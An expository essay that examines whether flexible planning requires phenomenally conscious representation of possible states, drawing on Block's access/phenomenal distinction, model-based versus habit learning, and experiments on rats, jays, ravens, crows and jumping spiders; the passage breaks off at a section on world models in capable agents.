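# Does flexible planning require conscious representation of possible future states?

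## The question and the three-step argument

Flexible planning means choosing actions by working out what they would lead to, in situations for which the agent neither inherited nor learned a ready response. People do it constantly, and some other animals seem to do it too. Philosophers, psychologists and neuroscientists disagree about whether it requires consciousness. In *The Evolutionary Functions of Consciousness*, Fitch, Allen and Roskies find widespread agreement among writers on the subject that consciousness makes cognition more flexible. Whether a creature could plan its way out of a new difficulty without any conscious experience is a separate question, and the answer depends a good deal on the meanings of "conscious" and "require".

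A driver on her way to a shop finds the usual road closed. The next left would take her to the back of the shop, but the car park there fills up on Saturdays, so she turns round and uses the ring road. She has never driven this route from this spot, so she works it out from her internal model of the area, which is her stored information about which states follow which actions. She rejects the other route because of a full car park that she has not seen that day. The full car park is a possible state, meaning a way the world could be, now or later, that the agent is not currently perceiving as actual. She certainly experiences some things at the junction, such as the barrier and perhaps some irritation. Does she also have to experience the possible states, or could she compare the routes without experiencing any of the comparison?

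Drivers' descriptions of their own thinking provide only limited evidence. In *The dynamic nature of cognition during wayfinding*, Spiers and Maguire (2008) had 20 London taxi drivers take customers around a video-game replica of central London. Immediately afterwards, each driver watched a recording of his driving and described what he had been thinking. Blocked streets often forced the drivers to re-plan. A few described checking a new plan by imagining the drive at high speed, but their descriptions of re-planning largely lacked mental imagery. This is some reason to doubt that planning a detour requires picturing the streets ahead. The drivers may still have had conscious thoughts about the route, since a person can think that a bridge will be clear without picturing it. Spiers and Maguire also acknowledge that verbal reports cover only the processes that people are aware of and can put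 into words, so they would not include any unconscious planning.

### The argument

The case for saying that the driver must have experienced the possible states runs as follows.

1. To plan flexibly, an agent must represent possible states.
2. To choose between possible states, the agent must bring its representations of them into a common inner space, where they are available together with its goals and its knowledge of the present situation.
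3. Whatever is in that space is phenomenally conscious: there is something it is like for the agent to have it there.
4. Therefore, an agent that plans flexibly must have phenomenally conscious representations of possible states.

Kanai, Chang and colleagues (2019), in *Information generation as a functional basis of consciousness*, defend a similar view. They propose that a core function of consciousness is to generate representations detached from current sensory input, which let an organism simulate actions before taking them. They also propose that consciousness emerged in evolution when organisms gained this ability. They connect it with model-based control (computing outcomes from an internal model) as opposed to habitual control (relying on values stored from past reward). Part of their evidence comes from a brain-damaged patient, DF, who could not report the angle of a slot but could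 post a letter through it. When the experimenters showed her the slot, turned off the light and made her wait a few seconds, she failed. Kanai and colleagues infer that acting on information that is no longer present requires conscious perception. The inference is suggestive, but remembering a slot for a few seconds is a very different task from comparing two routes to a shop.

Critics disagree with different steps of the argument. Some philosophers who explain intelligent behaviour by the continuing interaction of body and surroundings reject premise 1. They think the driver can deal with the barrier without any internal representation of the car park. Someone who accepts that representation may still reject premise 2, because specialised processes might each assess part of a route and pass on only that assessment. The best-known candidate for the common space is the global workspace, a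 proposed brain-wide system that makes one content at a time available to many specialised processes. A critic can accept that this system exists but hold that the simulation happens outside it.

Other critics grant all this machinery and ask why it should feel like anything. *The why of the phenomenal aspect of consciousness* (2022) objects that Kanai and colleagues never explain why only representations with a phenomenal aspect would let an organism simulate and plan. The objection seems right as far as it goes, since a satellite navigation unit represents routes that nobody has driven yet, and few people would credit it with experience for that reason. *The science of consciousness does not need another theory* (2020) raises a related worry that the proposal would strike many as too liberal if generating information meant only representing actual or counterfactual states of affairs. It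 also notes that Kanai and colleagues have something more specific in mind. A defender of premise 3 therefore has to explain what about the common space, besides its representations of what might happen, brings experience with it.

### Two ambiguities in "conscious"

Much of the later literature uses the philosopher Ned Block's distinction between phenomenal consciousness and access consciousness. In *On a Confusion About a Function of Consciousness*, Block (1994) uses "phenomenal consciousness" for experience itself. He admits that nobody can define it without circularity, and that one can only point to it, either with examples such as seeing, hearing and having pains or by saying that there is something it is like to be in the state. A state is access-conscious when a representation of its content is poised for use as a premise in reasoning and for the rational control of action and speech.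 Block does not insist on speech, because he wants to allow for access consciousness in chimpanzees. The driver's belief about the car park is access-conscious if she can reason from it, act on it and mention it to a passenger. This does not settle whether there is anything it is like for her to have the belief, or what it is like.

Block introduced the distinction to expose a fallacy that bears directly on planning. The neurosurgeon Wilder Penfield observed epileptic patients who had a seizure while walking, driving or playing the piano and carried on in a routine, mechanical way, reportedly without any consciousness. A driver in this state would presumably not have found her way around the closed road. The philosopher John Searle concluded that, since the patients lost consciousness and flexibility together, one function of consciousness is to promote flexibility.

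Block's main example is blindsight, in which people with damage to the primary visual cortex say they see nothing in part of the visual field, although some of them guess correctly what is there. These patients lack both experience of the information and access to it, and the missing access is enough to explain why they don't use the information of their own accord in reasoning or action. Blindsight therefore doesn't show that experience is what makes information usable. The same explanation could apply to Penfield's patients. Block considers it a legitimate hypothesis that the missing experience causes the missing access, but he objects to moving from an obvious function of access to an unobvious function of experience without noticing the step.

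Premise 3 makes it easy to slip from access consciousness to phenomenal consciousness. A common inner space makes its contents available for reasoning and the control of action, which is very nearly the definition of access consciousness. If "conscious" means access-conscious, premise 3 is close to trivial, and the modest conclusion is that planners have access to the contents they plan with. If it means phenomenally conscious, premise 3 is a substantial claim that needs its own support. When Kanai and colleagues look for the functions of consciousness, they count people as conscious if they are awake and can say confidently what they have been shown. This criterion is much closer to access than to experience, so even if they are right about the functions, their finding does not by itself establish statement 4.

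Another ambiguity is whether "conscious" describes a creature or one of its mental states. Rosenthal and Weisberg (2025), in *Concepts and Definitions of Consciousness*, call a creature conscious when it is awake and responsive to stimulation. State consciousness belongs to particular perceptions, thoughts and feelings, and distinguishes them from unconscious ones. A person who perceives something subliminally is awake, but that perception is not conscious. Rosenthal and Weisberg suggest that some animals, perhaps lizards and frogs, are conscious although their mental states never are. The conclusion of the three-step argument is about mental states, namely the driver's representations of the bridge and the full car park, so the fact that people don't plan detours under anaesthesia doesn't support it. Some writers use "creature consciousness" in a stronger sense, to mean having a subjective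 perspective at all. This allows an intermediate position, that only a subject of experience can plan but the simulating itself is not experienced.

The philosophers Shepherd and Bayne (2024), in *How to think about the functions of consciousness*, add that "can it be done unconsciously?" can mean several things: whether an unconscious creature can do it, whether a creature can do it without being aware of doing it, or whether a creature can do it without being conscious of the stimulus involved. In the case of the closed road, for example, the driver might see the barrier and turn round without being aware that she had weighed up anything. If an experimenter flashes a cue too briefly for people to see and finds that it sways their choices, the experiment has tested only whether they need to be conscious of the cue. It doesn't show whether they were conscious of the outcomes they compared.

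### How strong a requirement?

"Requires" is also ambiguous. Necessity in principle means that no possible system could plan flexibly without phenomenal consciousness, while necessity in us means that humans and similar animals cannot, given how their brains plan. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Consciousness* (2004) draws a similar distinction between constitutive and contingent roles. Access consciousness may simply consist in making information widely available, in which case neither could exist without the other. Phenomenal consciousness may instead be one of several ways to produce a unified representation of the world, and the one our ancestors happened to evolve.

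Block's comparison with a hydraulic computer shows how the claim that flexible planning requires experience in principle differs from the claim that it requires experience in humans. The water in a hydraulic computer does real work, and the machine will not run normally without it. An electrical computer might carry out the same operations without water, but this would not show that the water in the hydraulic computer does nothing. Experience could be like the water. A machine that planned flexibly without experience would refute the claim about necessity in principle, but humans might still need experience to plan. An experiment in which people lost the ability to plan whenever they lost the relevant experience would be evidence only about people.

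The difference also affects what follows from the premises together, since the conclusion can be no more general than the least general premise. Suppose every possible planner has to represent possible states, but only brains like ours have the common inner space. Then even if the rest of the argument is sound, its conclusion applies only to creatures with such brains.

Shepherd and Bayne think the preoccupation with necessity is a mistake. In their capacity-based approach, the mind is a structured collection of capacities, such as seeing, remembering and reasoning, which are related in various ways. For example, ordinary vision presupposes edge detection, and using external symbols arguably enables people to develop sophisticated arithmetic. Seeing faces enhances the ability to tell what others are feeling, though people can usually do this without seeing them. Speaking inhibits verbal working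 memory. Shepherd and Bayne want researchers to ask which of these relations an aspect of consciousness has to a given capacity.

Experience could be related to planning in several ways without being necessary for it. It might enable planning in people by helping them acquire the ability, which they could later exercise without it. It might enhance planning, so that the driver considers four routes instead of two or remembers in time that it is Saturday. It could even interfere with planning, since Shepherd and Bayne mention a disputed claim that consciousness impairs some forms of decision-making. Or the same brain activity might produce both the experience and the planning, with the experience contributing nothing to the choice.

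Asking only whether consciousness is necessary for flexible planning hides most of these differences. One clear case of unconscious planning would refute the necessity claim, but consciousness might still play a part in typical planning, or in planning under special circumstances. Proving necessity wouldn't explain very much either. As Shepherd and Bayne observe, a car may need a working starter to reach 180 mph, but its engine and aerodynamics explain its speed. They also warn against assuming that consciousness does the same job in every kind of system, since the same petrol has very different effects in different vehicles.

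A recent experiment shows how easily the weaker and stronger claims can be confused. In *How attention simplifies mental representations for planning*, da Silva Castanheira, He and colleagues (2026) asked people to navigate mazes on a screen and then rate how aware they had been of each obstacle. Participants reported more awareness of obstacles that mattered to an efficient plan, and awareness of one obstacle tended to go with awareness of those close to it. In discussing the results, da Silva Castanheira and colleagues argue that planning of this kind probably requires people to represent the task consciously. The ratings fit that view, but they fit equally well if awareness improves the plan without being necessary for it, or if attention produces both the awareness and the plan. The ratings also concern actual obstacles that participants were looking at or had just seen, so they don't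 show whether anyone experienced the routes they considered and rejected.

Shepherd and Bayne's advice is good for studying what consciousness does in human planning, but it doesn't remove the need to ask whether planning requires consciousness. Only if it does can we conclude that a creature has experiences from the mere fact that it plans. If experience merely improves planning, a creature that plans tolerably well may do so without it.

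This matters because many people think a being's moral standing depends at least partly on whether it is conscious. Fitch and colleagues name animal welfare, artificial intelligence and the treatment of unresponsive patients with brain damage as areas where an account of what consciousness does would have practical effects. If flexible planning requires phenomenal consciousness in principle, every flexible planner has experiences, whatever it is made of. If the requirement holds only in us, planning is good evidence of experience in an animal whose brain works like ours and much weaker evidence in a machine. A failure to plan doesn't count against experience on either reading, since a creature might feel pain and be unable to plan at all.

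## What makes planning flexible

Much behaviour prepares for the future without planning. Yong (2008), in *Bird-brained jays can plan for the future*, gives the example of migrating birds, which are probably reacting to present signs that the season is about to change. The driver at the closed road, by contrast, chose a road by working out where it would take her. An onlooker could easily confuse the two, since both the bird and the driver do something now that helps them later. Anyone who wants to treat planning as a sign of experience therefore first needs a way to distinguish it from behaviour like the birds'.

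### Reflexes, habits and plans

Psychologists distinguish several ways an animal can come to act. In a reflex, a stimulus triggers a fixed response, as when a puff of air makes a person blink. A Pavlovian response is a reaction to something the animal has learned to treat as a sign of something else. Pavlov's dogs salivated at a signal that food was coming, although salivating did nothing to bring the food. Pigeons will often keep pecking at a lit disc that signals food even when every peck cancels the food. A habit is an action the animal repeats in a certain situation because it has led to a reward there before. Under model-based control, the animal works out what each available action would lead to and compares the results.

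In *Planning, Memory, and Decision Making*, Seed, Clayton and colleagues identify goal-directed action by two criteria from the psychologist Anthony Dickinson. The goal criterion requires an action to change as soon as its outcome gains or loses value, before the animal can find out what the action now brings. An animal acting from habit fails this criterion. The instrumental criterion requires the animal to be sensitive to whether its action causes the outcome, which the pecking pigeon is not.

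| Kind of control | What prompts the action | If the outcome loses its value | If the action stops producing the outcome |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reflex | A stimulus | No change | No change |
| Pavlovian response | A sign that something is coming | Some responses change at once | Little change while the sign still holds good |
| Habit | A situation in which the action has paid off | Change only after trying the action again | Gradual change |
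| Model-based control | The predicted outcome | Change at once | Change as soon as the animal corrects its model |

Learning theorists describe habits with a simple updating rule:

V ← V + α(r − V)

V is the value the animal has stored for an action in a particular situation, and r is the reward the action has just brought. The learning rate, α, is a number between 0 and 1 that determines how far a single experience moves the stored value. The arrow means that the result on the right replaces the old V. V goes up if the reward is better than V and down if it is worse. V is only a number, so it doesn't show whether the reward was food, water or something else.

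A planner calculates the value of an action when it needs to choose:

Q(s, a) = Σ P(s′ | s, a) × (R(s′) + γ × max Q(s′, a′))

Q(s, a) is the value of taking action a in the present state s. P(s′ | s, a) is the probability that this action leads to a new state s′, and Σ sums over all the states that might follow. R(s′) is what the new state is worth to the animal now. a′ is any action available in the new state, and max takes the value of the best one. The discount factor γ, between 0 and 1, makes later rewards count for less. The formula is recursive because Q appears on both sides. To value an action, the planner has to value the actions that would come after it, and so on until it reaches the end or stops looking ahead.

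Suppose two animals have learned that the left branch of a passage leads to food, worth 10 to them, and the right branch to water, worth 6. One is a habit learner, which has stored 10 for left and 6 for right. The other is a planner, which calculates the same values from its internal model. Both go left. The experimenter then lets them eat as much as they like somewhere else, until food is worth 0 to them. The planner uses the new value of food in its calculation, gets 0 for left and 6 for right, and goes right at once. The habit learner still has 10 stored for left, so it keeps going left and getting food it doesn't want. With a learning rate of 0.2, the stored value falls to 8 after the first visit, 6.4 after the second and 5.12 after the third. Left is now worth less than right, so the habit learner switches.

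The example assumes that an animal always takes the option with the higher value, but real animals don't always do this. In *What can associative learning do for planning?*, Lind (2018) uses a common rule that makes higher-valued actions more likely but leaves some room for exploration. With his settings, the habit learner's chance of going left would fall from 98% to 88%, 60% and then 29% over the three disappointments. The planner would almost always go right from the start.

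Adding an earlier choice shows what the recursion does. Before reaching the fork, the animal passes a door to a nest box worth 7. While food is worth 10, it should walk past the door, because the fork offers something better. Once the animal is full, the best option at the fork is water, worth 6, so it should enter the nest box instead (ignoring any discount for delay). Although it has never had a bad outcome at the door or the fork, the change in the value of food alters its earlier decision because it knows how the places connect.

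Planning takes more effort than habit, and planning with a wrong model of the world leads to wrong choices. Seed and colleagues suggest that in stable surroundings an animal may do better to repeat what has worked, which is quicker and less error-prone. Most animals that can plan probably rely on habit much of the time, as people do on the way to work.

### The devaluation test

Experimenters can put real animals in much the same position. In the early 1980s Christopher Adams and Anthony Dickinson let rats press a lever for one kind of food pellet and gave them another kind for free. They then made some rats ill after they ate the pellets they had worked for, and others after they ate the free ones, so that each rat developed an aversion to one of the foods. When the rats were put back with the lever and given no pellets, those with an aversion to the pellets they had worked for pressed it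 less than the others.

Because the lever delivered nothing in the final test, no rat could learn from pressing that its pellets had become nasty. If pellets had kept coming, a habit learner would also have slowed down after a few unpleasant mouthfuls. The lack of pellets should have discouraged both groups equally, so the rats must have combined two facts they had learned separately, that pressing brought these pellets and that these pellets were now bad. A stored value for pressing wouldn't allow this, since it isn't linked to any particular food.

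The same species can pass or fail depending on its training. Seed and colleagues note that after overtraining, an action can stop depending on the current value of its goal. The test therefore shows what controls a given action at a given time, so one failure doesn't show that an animal can't plan. Passing is also a modest achievement, because a rat needs to look only one step ahead. Seed and colleagues allow that its behaviour might be explained either by a belief about what pressing causes and a desire for the result, or by associations from the action to the outcome and its value. Either would give the rat some model-based control.

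Goal-directed action also seems effortful in a way that habit doesn't, and Seed and colleagues remark that the contrast sounds very like the one between conscious and unconscious processing in people. The resemblance may mislead, because psychologists usually call human behaviour automatic if people can do it alongside another task, whereas an animal's action counts as habitual if it doesn't change when the value of its outcome does. Seed and colleagues say that nobody knows whether the same process produces both. They propose giving animals something to remember while they act, to see whether this disrupts goal-directed actions more than habits. If it did, that would show only that goal-directed action draws on limited resources, not whether the animal experiences anything while using them.

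The instrumental criterion is hard to apply to navigation. When a lost honeybee recognises a landmark, it can apparently calculate the direction and distance to its hive and fly a route it has never flown before. Seed and colleagues don't think a conditioned response could explain this, but they also doubt that the bee represents its own flying as the cause of its arrival. It may therefore fail the instrumental criterion even though its behaviour looks a lot like planning. Dickinson's answer is that goal-directed action must meet the goal criterion but need not meet the instrumental one, though meeting both is enough to establish it. This seems sensible, since working out where a flight would end doesn't obviously require a concept of causation. Whether the bee considers more than one possible flight is a separate question.

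### A wasp's routine and a jay's breakfast

The digger wasp is the standard example of elaborate behaviour without planning. The female paralyses a cricket, drags it to her burrow, leaves it at the entrance while she inspects the inside, and then pulls it in as food for her young. The nineteenth-century French naturalist Jean-Henri Fabre moved the cricket a short distance while the wasp was inside. She dragged it back to the entrance and went in to inspect the burrow again. Fabre did this forty times, and she never pulled the cricket straight in. The cricket's arrival at the entrance seems to trigger an inspection, even if the wasp has just made one. Shanahan makes the general point in *The Brain's Connective Core and its Role in Animal Cognition* that an innate sequence such as nest-building need not involve planning, however complex it is.

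Fabre's reports are more mixed than the popular story. In another group of wasps, he found that some skipped the inspection after two or three interruptions. This behavior is slightly flexible, but the response may simply have weakened with repetition, and there is no reason here to think that the wasps compared the results of inspecting and not inspecting.

Scrub jays, which belong to the crow family, are a harder case. They hide food and recover it later, and the urge is so strong that they will hide stones if they have no suitable food. In 2007 Caroline Raby and three co-workers published an experiment testing whether the birds could provide for a particular morning. As Yong describes it, eight jays lived in cages with a room at each end. In the evenings they ate powdered pine nuts, which they couldn't hide, then went without food overnight. Each morning they spent two hours in one of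 the end rooms. They always got breakfast in one room and never in the other. After three mornings in each, the jays received whole pine nuts in the evening, with trays of sand in both rooms. They hid three times as many nuts in the room without breakfast.

The jays might have hidden food in that room only because they associated it with hunger. Raby therefore ran a second experiment in which the jays got peanuts for breakfast in one room and dog kibble in the other. When given both foods to hide, they tended to put each food in the room that usually lacked it.

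The great strength of these experiments is that Raby's jays had only one chance to hide food, so they had no earlier success to repeat. Amodio, Brea and colleagues (2021) explain why this matters in *Testing two competing hypotheses for Eurasian jays' caching for the future*. In most other experiments of this kind, jays hid food, recovered it, and then hid food again. Some of those experiments seemed to show that jays would store a food they would lack later even when they had just eaten their fill of it. But a jay that recovers food it wants may remember hiding it, and this may strengthen its tendency to hide the same food in the same place. By the second or third round, it could be repeating what worked before without considering the future.

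The psychologist Sara Shettleworth proposed another explanation. Jays may tend to spread each kind of food around, and so hide peanuts away from places they associate with peanuts. This would be useful in the wild, because a thief that found one store would not get everything. It would also produce both of Raby's results. Amodio and colleagues mention some field evidence of a similar tendency in American crows, which carried walnuts up to two kilometres and never hid them near the trees they came from.

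Amodio and colleagues tested whether Eurasian jays plan for future meals or just spread each food evenly, using three compartments and two foods. The available compartment changed on a three-day cycle and the food on a two-day cycle. A bird might get peanuts in compartment A on days 1 and 7, and macadamia nuts there on day 4. A jay that followed the pattern would expect to be in A with macadamia nuts on day 10, so it should hide peanuts there to have both foods. A jay that evened out its stores should hide macadamia nuts there, because it had found them in A less often.

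The six birds tested did neither. A statistical comparison of explanations gave a 99.7% probability to the one in which each bird had its own favourite foods and ignored the compartments. A simpler version, with food on some days and an empty bowl on others, again favoured indifference to the compartments (72%) over spreading (16%) and planning (0.2%). These results count against large effects of either kind in this set-up, but they don't show that scrub jays cannot plan. Each bird had only one test in each version, and training visits lasted 15 minutes, compared with two hours in Raby's study. The changing pattern was also much harder to learn than the fact that one room never had breakfast.

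*Dimensions of corvid consciousness* reports that Raby's result did not replicate in Canada jays. However, Brea, Clayton and Gerstner (2023), in *Computational models of episodic-like memory in food-caching birds*, think that the sample of six birds may have been too small.

Brea and colleagues also built a simulated jay that does not plan. It remembers what it hid, where and how long ago, and its tendency to hide food in a given place changes with experience. Finding a cache there in good condition strengthens the tendency, and finding it missing or rotten weakens it. The tendency also rises slowly if the bird has been hungry there. This last rule covers experiments such as Raby's, in which the birds recovered no caches during training. The simulated jay stores more food in the room where it has been hungry, without having to think about the next day.

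Across 28 published experiments, the simulation did at least as well as a version that replayed past events to predict what would happen to a cache. With as many simulated birds as real ones, it reproduced the most important statistical results about half the time, and with ten times as many, it reproduced 85 to 90% of them. However, Brea and colleagues adjusted the settings separately for each experiment, and with a single group of settings for all of them, the simple models failed to capture how much the experiments differed. The simple models' success shows that planning isn't necessary to explain the results, but it is weaker evidence that real jays work this way, especially as Brea and colleagues compared their model with only one kind of planner.

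### Ravens with stones and bottle caps

Birds that hide food may have inherited an ability specific to that task. Kabadayi and Osvath (2017), in *Ravens parallel great apes in flexible planning for tool-use and bartering*, avoided this problem by testing ravens on tool use and bartering, for which they have no known predisposition. Ravens don't normally use tools, and nobody has seen them barter in the wild.

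Five hand-raised ravens took part, four in each task. In the tool task, they learned to open a box containing food with a stone of a particular size. In the bartering task, they learned to swap a bottle cap for food. They also had experience with other objects that were useless. In the main test, a raven could choose from a tray holding the right object and three useless ones, then had to wait 15 minutes before the box or the trading partner appeared somewhere else. The birds chose the right object on all eight first trials and later used it in six. Over the whole test, they picked up and used the stone in 79% of trials and chose 143 bottle caps out of a possible 144.

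The ravens did about as well when the delay was 17 hours, with success rates of 89% for stones and 96% for bottle caps. Kabadayi and Osvath also added a small piece of food to the tray, so that the birds had to give it up for a better reward later. The ravens still took the stone or cap in about 73% of trials when the delay was 15 minutes, and in every trial when they could use it right away. Kabadayi and Osvath argue that if the objects had become valuable in themselves, the delay should have made no difference. They also argue that success on the first trials rules out habit.

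Lind's simulation casts doubt on both arguments. It extends the habit rule by allowing objects and places to acquire value of their own:

v ← v + α(u + w − v)

The value of a behaviour towards something the animal perceives, such as picking up a stone, is v. The sum u + w replaces the reward r from the earlier rule, where u is the inborn value of what comes next and w is the value it has gained by leading to good things in the past. The box gains value because it leads to food, and picking up the stone then gains value because it leads to the box. Animal trainers use the same effect when they follow a click with food until a rabbit will work just to hear the click.

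Lind set the learning rate at 0.2 and the value of the main food reward at 6, and gave every behaviour an initial value of 1. If nothing has any learned value at the start and we ignore a small penalty for acting, eight rewarded trials raise the value of picking up the stone to about 3. The 35 training trials with the bottle cap raise the value of picking it up to almost 6, while five fruitless encounters with a useless object lower the value of picking that up to about 0.3. The simulated raven therefore strongly favours the right object before its first test, without having computed anything about what will happen in 15 minutes.

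Lind ran 500 simulated birds through the experiments. Like the ravens, they chose well at first, did worse when the small food reward competed with a delayed one, and chose almost perfectly when they could use the object immediately. Lind points out that in this last test the reward followed every correct choice at once. The same model also reproduced the weaker performance of orangutans and bonobos in an earlier study by Mulcahy and Call, in which the apes had less training and no chance to learn beforehand that the wrong tools were useless. The model underestimated the ravens' success with the stone, perhaps because the real birds had long experience of people and objects.

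In Lind's simulations, a simple habit learner that valued only the rewards themselves failed and came to prefer the small food reward. The raven results are therefore good evidence against the simplest kind of habit, but much weaker evidence for planning. In a reply to critics, Osvath and Kabadayi defined flexible planning as choosing for a future that the animal cannot yet perceive, in a kind of task for which it has no inborn predisposition. Lind points out that his simulated birds meet this definition, although they cannot simulate an outcome or reorganise what they know. If planning means working out what an action would lead to, the definition is too broad.

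A version of the devaluation test would help distinguish planning from reliance on Lind's stored values. Experimenters could train ravens to trade bottle caps for a particular food, make that food unattractive with no caps present, and then offer the tray. A raven relying on stored values should still take the cap on the first trial, while a planner should lose interest in it. Feeding the bird until it is full would not work with a 17-hour delay, because a planner might expect to be hungry again by then. Lind recommends testing animals without reward so that they cannot learn during the test.

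Boeckle, Schiestl and colleagues (2020), in *New Caledonian crows plan for specific future tool use*, partly answered the objection about valuable objects. Their crows saw a baited apparatus, chose from five objects five minutes later, and got access to the apparatus ten minutes after that. The crows chose the tool that suited the apparatus they had seen and passed over tools that had been useful elsewhere, so a general liking for useful tools can't explain their choices. A crow could still have learned which tool goes with which apparatus and remembered the apparatus for five minutes. This would be less than a full calculation of outcomes, but it comes close to what a person does when packing a tin opener for a camping trip.

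### Spiders that take the long way round

*Portia* is a genus of jumping spiders that hunt other spiders, often by roundabout routes. In 2016 Fiona Cross and Robert Jackson published tests of 15 species of spider-eating jumping spiders, including *Portia*. Each spider started on top of a tower from which it could see two boxes, only one of which contained prey. Both boxes were too far to jump to, and the platform below stood in water, which these spiders avoid. To get to a box, the spider had to climb down and take a winding walkway. It could not see the prey after leaving the tower, and sometimes it had to pass the wrong walkway before reaching the right one. All 15 species chose the right walkway more often than the wrong one.

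The prey was out of view and the spiders had not learned the route by walking it, so something they saw from the tower must have guided them. But they need not have compared two imagined journeys. Earlier work by Michael Tarsitano and Richard Andrew suggests that *Portia* selects a route while looking around. The spider scans along continuous features that lead from the prey and turns back when it meets a gap, so its gaze settles more and more on the complete route. It could then remember where that route begins and head for it. On this account, the spider chooses its route mostly by following a few rules for moving its eyes, and it needs no general ability to predict the results of its actions.

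Simulations give another reason for caution about detours. The editorial in *Comparative animal consciousness* (2023) describes work by Tjøstheim and co-workers in which different simulated strategies produced detours resembling those of different species. The shape of an animal's path may therefore reveal little about how the animal chose it. A more informative experiment would test whether *Portia* abandons a detour if it learns, on its way down from the tower, that its prey is worthless. The spider's routes are impressive because they are new to it, but the experiments provide little evidence about whether it can use its knowledge of a route for anything else.

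### How general does planning have to be?

An animal can be flexible in one respect and rigid in another. The spider finds new means to a goal that it may have inherited. A rat in the devaluation test responds to a new value for a familiar outcome, but has only a familiar action to perform or withhold. The driver can adapt both her means and her goals. If her passenger suddenly needed a hospital, she could use what she knows about the roads for a purpose she had never considered.

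A new means to a goal can be hard to interpret, because an animal may find it by accident. In Kabadayi and Osvath's tool task, one raven found a way to open the box without the stone on her ninth trial, so they had to leave her out of the later tool tests. Her solution was new, but it is much less certain that she worked it out in advance. Shanahan counts success as planning only if it comes on the first trial and doesn't result from luck or extensive trial and error. After one success, the animal can just repeat what it did. He regards the need to search through alternative sequences of actions as the mark of a real planning task.

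Shanahan is most interested in new combinations of existing knowledge. His main example is a New Caledonian crow called Betty, who bent a straight piece of wire into a hook and used it to lift a bucket of food out of a tube. He suggests that she combined bending pliable materials with retrieving food using tools, which she had not previously connected. He notes that four-year-old children consistently fail at wire-bending, while eight-year-olds typically succeed. Researchers have since seen wild-caught crows of Betty's species bend plant stems when making tools, which makes her performance less mysterious. She may have applied an existing technique to an unusual material, which would still be flexible but would require less invention.

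Seed and colleagues propose a more direct test for new combinations. Jays would first learn that one food rots after they hide it and another ripens. Separately, using a food that does neither, they would learn that they can recover food from one tray after a short delay and from another only after a long one. They would then get their first chance to hide the perishable and ripening foods in those trays. A bird that put the perishable food in the short-delay tray and the ripening food in the long-delay tray would have combined two lessons that it had never had reason to combine. Neither Lind's stored values nor a simple rule for spreading food would obviously produce that result.

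Flexibility also varies with how far ahead an animal can look. *Why might animals remember?* mentions tool sequences of three steps in crows and up to five in great apes. If an animal has four options at each step, there are 64 possible three-step sequences and 1,024 five-step ones, so a longer sequence can be much harder to find unless each step makes the next one obvious. Shanahan suspects that some tool-sequence experiments are easy in this way, because the apparatus leaves the bird few sensible things to try. Betty had far more options, even though her solution took only a few actions.

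An agent can score highly in one of these respects and badly in the others. A chess program looks many moves ahead but plans only in chess, while a rat that passes the devaluation test may look only one step ahead but could perhaps do so for many foods and actions. No obvious point on any of these scales separates planners from everything else, which makes the claim that planning requires consciousness harder to defend. If predicting one step ahead counts as planning, the claim implies that a rat deciding whether to press a lever consciously represents pellets that aren't there. If only open-ended planning like the driver's counts, the claim is easier to believe of people, but its defenders have to explain why experience becomes necessary as planning becomes more general.

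## Whether flexible planning needs represented possible states

According to premise 1 of the three-step argument, an agent cannot plan flexibly unless it represents possible states. Schlosser, in *Embodied cognition and temporally extended agency*, uses a minimal notion of a representation as a stand-in, an internal state that is about something and can initiate and guide action. The driver's stand-in for the full car park might be a mental picture, a sentence or just a pattern of activity in her brain. The premise requires only that something in her head is about the car park and helps to make her turn round.

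### Trying things out in the head

The psychologist Kenneth Craik gave the classic version of this idea in *The Nature of Explanation* (1943). He suggested that an organism with a "small-scale model" of the world and of its own possible actions could try out alternatives, pick the best and prepare for situations before they arose. A model in Craik's sense has to work in the same way as the thing it models in the respects that matter, but it doesn't have to look like it. One of his examples was Kelvin's tide-predictor, a machine of pulleys and levers that looks nothing like the sea but moves in a pattern that matches the rise and fall of the tides. People can run the machine faster than the real tides, so they can predict when high water will come.

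Edward Tolman thought rats had something similar, which he called a cognitive map. In *Cognitive Maps in Rats and Men* (1948), he described rats that wandered through a maze for ten days without finding any food. When food appeared at the end on day 11, they soon made as few mistakes as rats that had found food there every day. A habit learner would have had to start learning on day 11, since nothing it had done in the maze had been rewarded before. In another experiment, Tolman and his co-workers blocked a roundabout path to food and gave rats a choice of 18 new ones. The most popular one, chosen by about a third of the rats, ran almost straight towards where the food had been. However, there was a lamp near the food, so some rats may just have headed for the light.

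In *Darwin's Dangerous Idea* (1995), the philosopher Daniel Dennett explains how such a map or model is useful. A Skinnerian creature, named after the psychologist B. F. Skinner, tries out actions in the world and repeats the successful ones. A Popperian creature first tests possible actions in an inner environment and discards the bad ones. It is named after the philosopher Karl Popper, who said that this kind of testing lets our hypotheses die in our stead. Dennett thinks the inner environment must carry enough information about the world to weed out most foolish moves, without having to be a replica of it.

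This explains why evolution might favour animals that represent possible states. Craik and Dennett describe one good way to plan, but premise 1 is the stronger claim that there is no other way.

### Planning without representations

The roboticist Rodney Brooks argued in 1991 that the world is its own best model. A robot that keeps checking its surroundings doesn't need to store and update an internal copy of them. Some philosophers explain much of human behaviour in a similar way, saying that people directly perceive affordances, which are opportunities for action. Much of driving fits this description, as when a driver sees a gap in the traffic wide enough to pull into.

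The philosophers Andy Clark and Josefa Toribio replied in 1994 that such cases are easy, because everything the agent needs is in its surroundings. They called thought about absent or abstract things "representation-hungry". The driver's thought about the car park seems a clear example. Jan Degenaar and Erik Myin disagree, and suggest that imagining something may consist of re-enacting past perceptions, which need not have involved representations either. Schlosser objects that direct perception seems to require the thing perceived to be present, and that re-enactment does not show how to explain hypothetical reasoning.

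Even if the re-enactment account works, it may not help the opponents of premise 1. If the driver turns round because she re-enacts the sight of last Saturday's car park, her re-enactment is an internal state that is about something absent and guides her action, which is enough to make it a stand-in.

Schlosser's argument concerns plans that people carry out over time. Suppose a man decides to go on holiday in April somewhere with beautiful beaches, and over the following weeks chooses a place and books a flight. Affordances can't explain this, because much of what he does is independent of his present surroundings. Habit can't explain it if he has never taken such a holiday before. Deciding to invite a friend to dinner might consist simply in becoming disposed to ask her on seeing her at work, but the holiday plan is at first too vague to correspond to any particular action. Schlosser concludes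 that representations provide the only plausible current explanation, but doesn't claim to have proved that no other is possible.

Schlosser's argument supports a stored representation of the goal better than it supports representations of possible states. The man can stick to his plan for months without thinking again about the holidays he rejected. Schlosser also grants his opponents, for the sake of argument, that thought about absent things needs no representations, and the driver must think about absent things when she compares two roads.

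### What a capable agent must know

Richens, Abel and colleagues (2025) do not propose a mechanism in *General agents contain world models*, but they prove that anyone who knows how a sufficiently capable agent would pursue various goals can work out how the agent's environment behaves.

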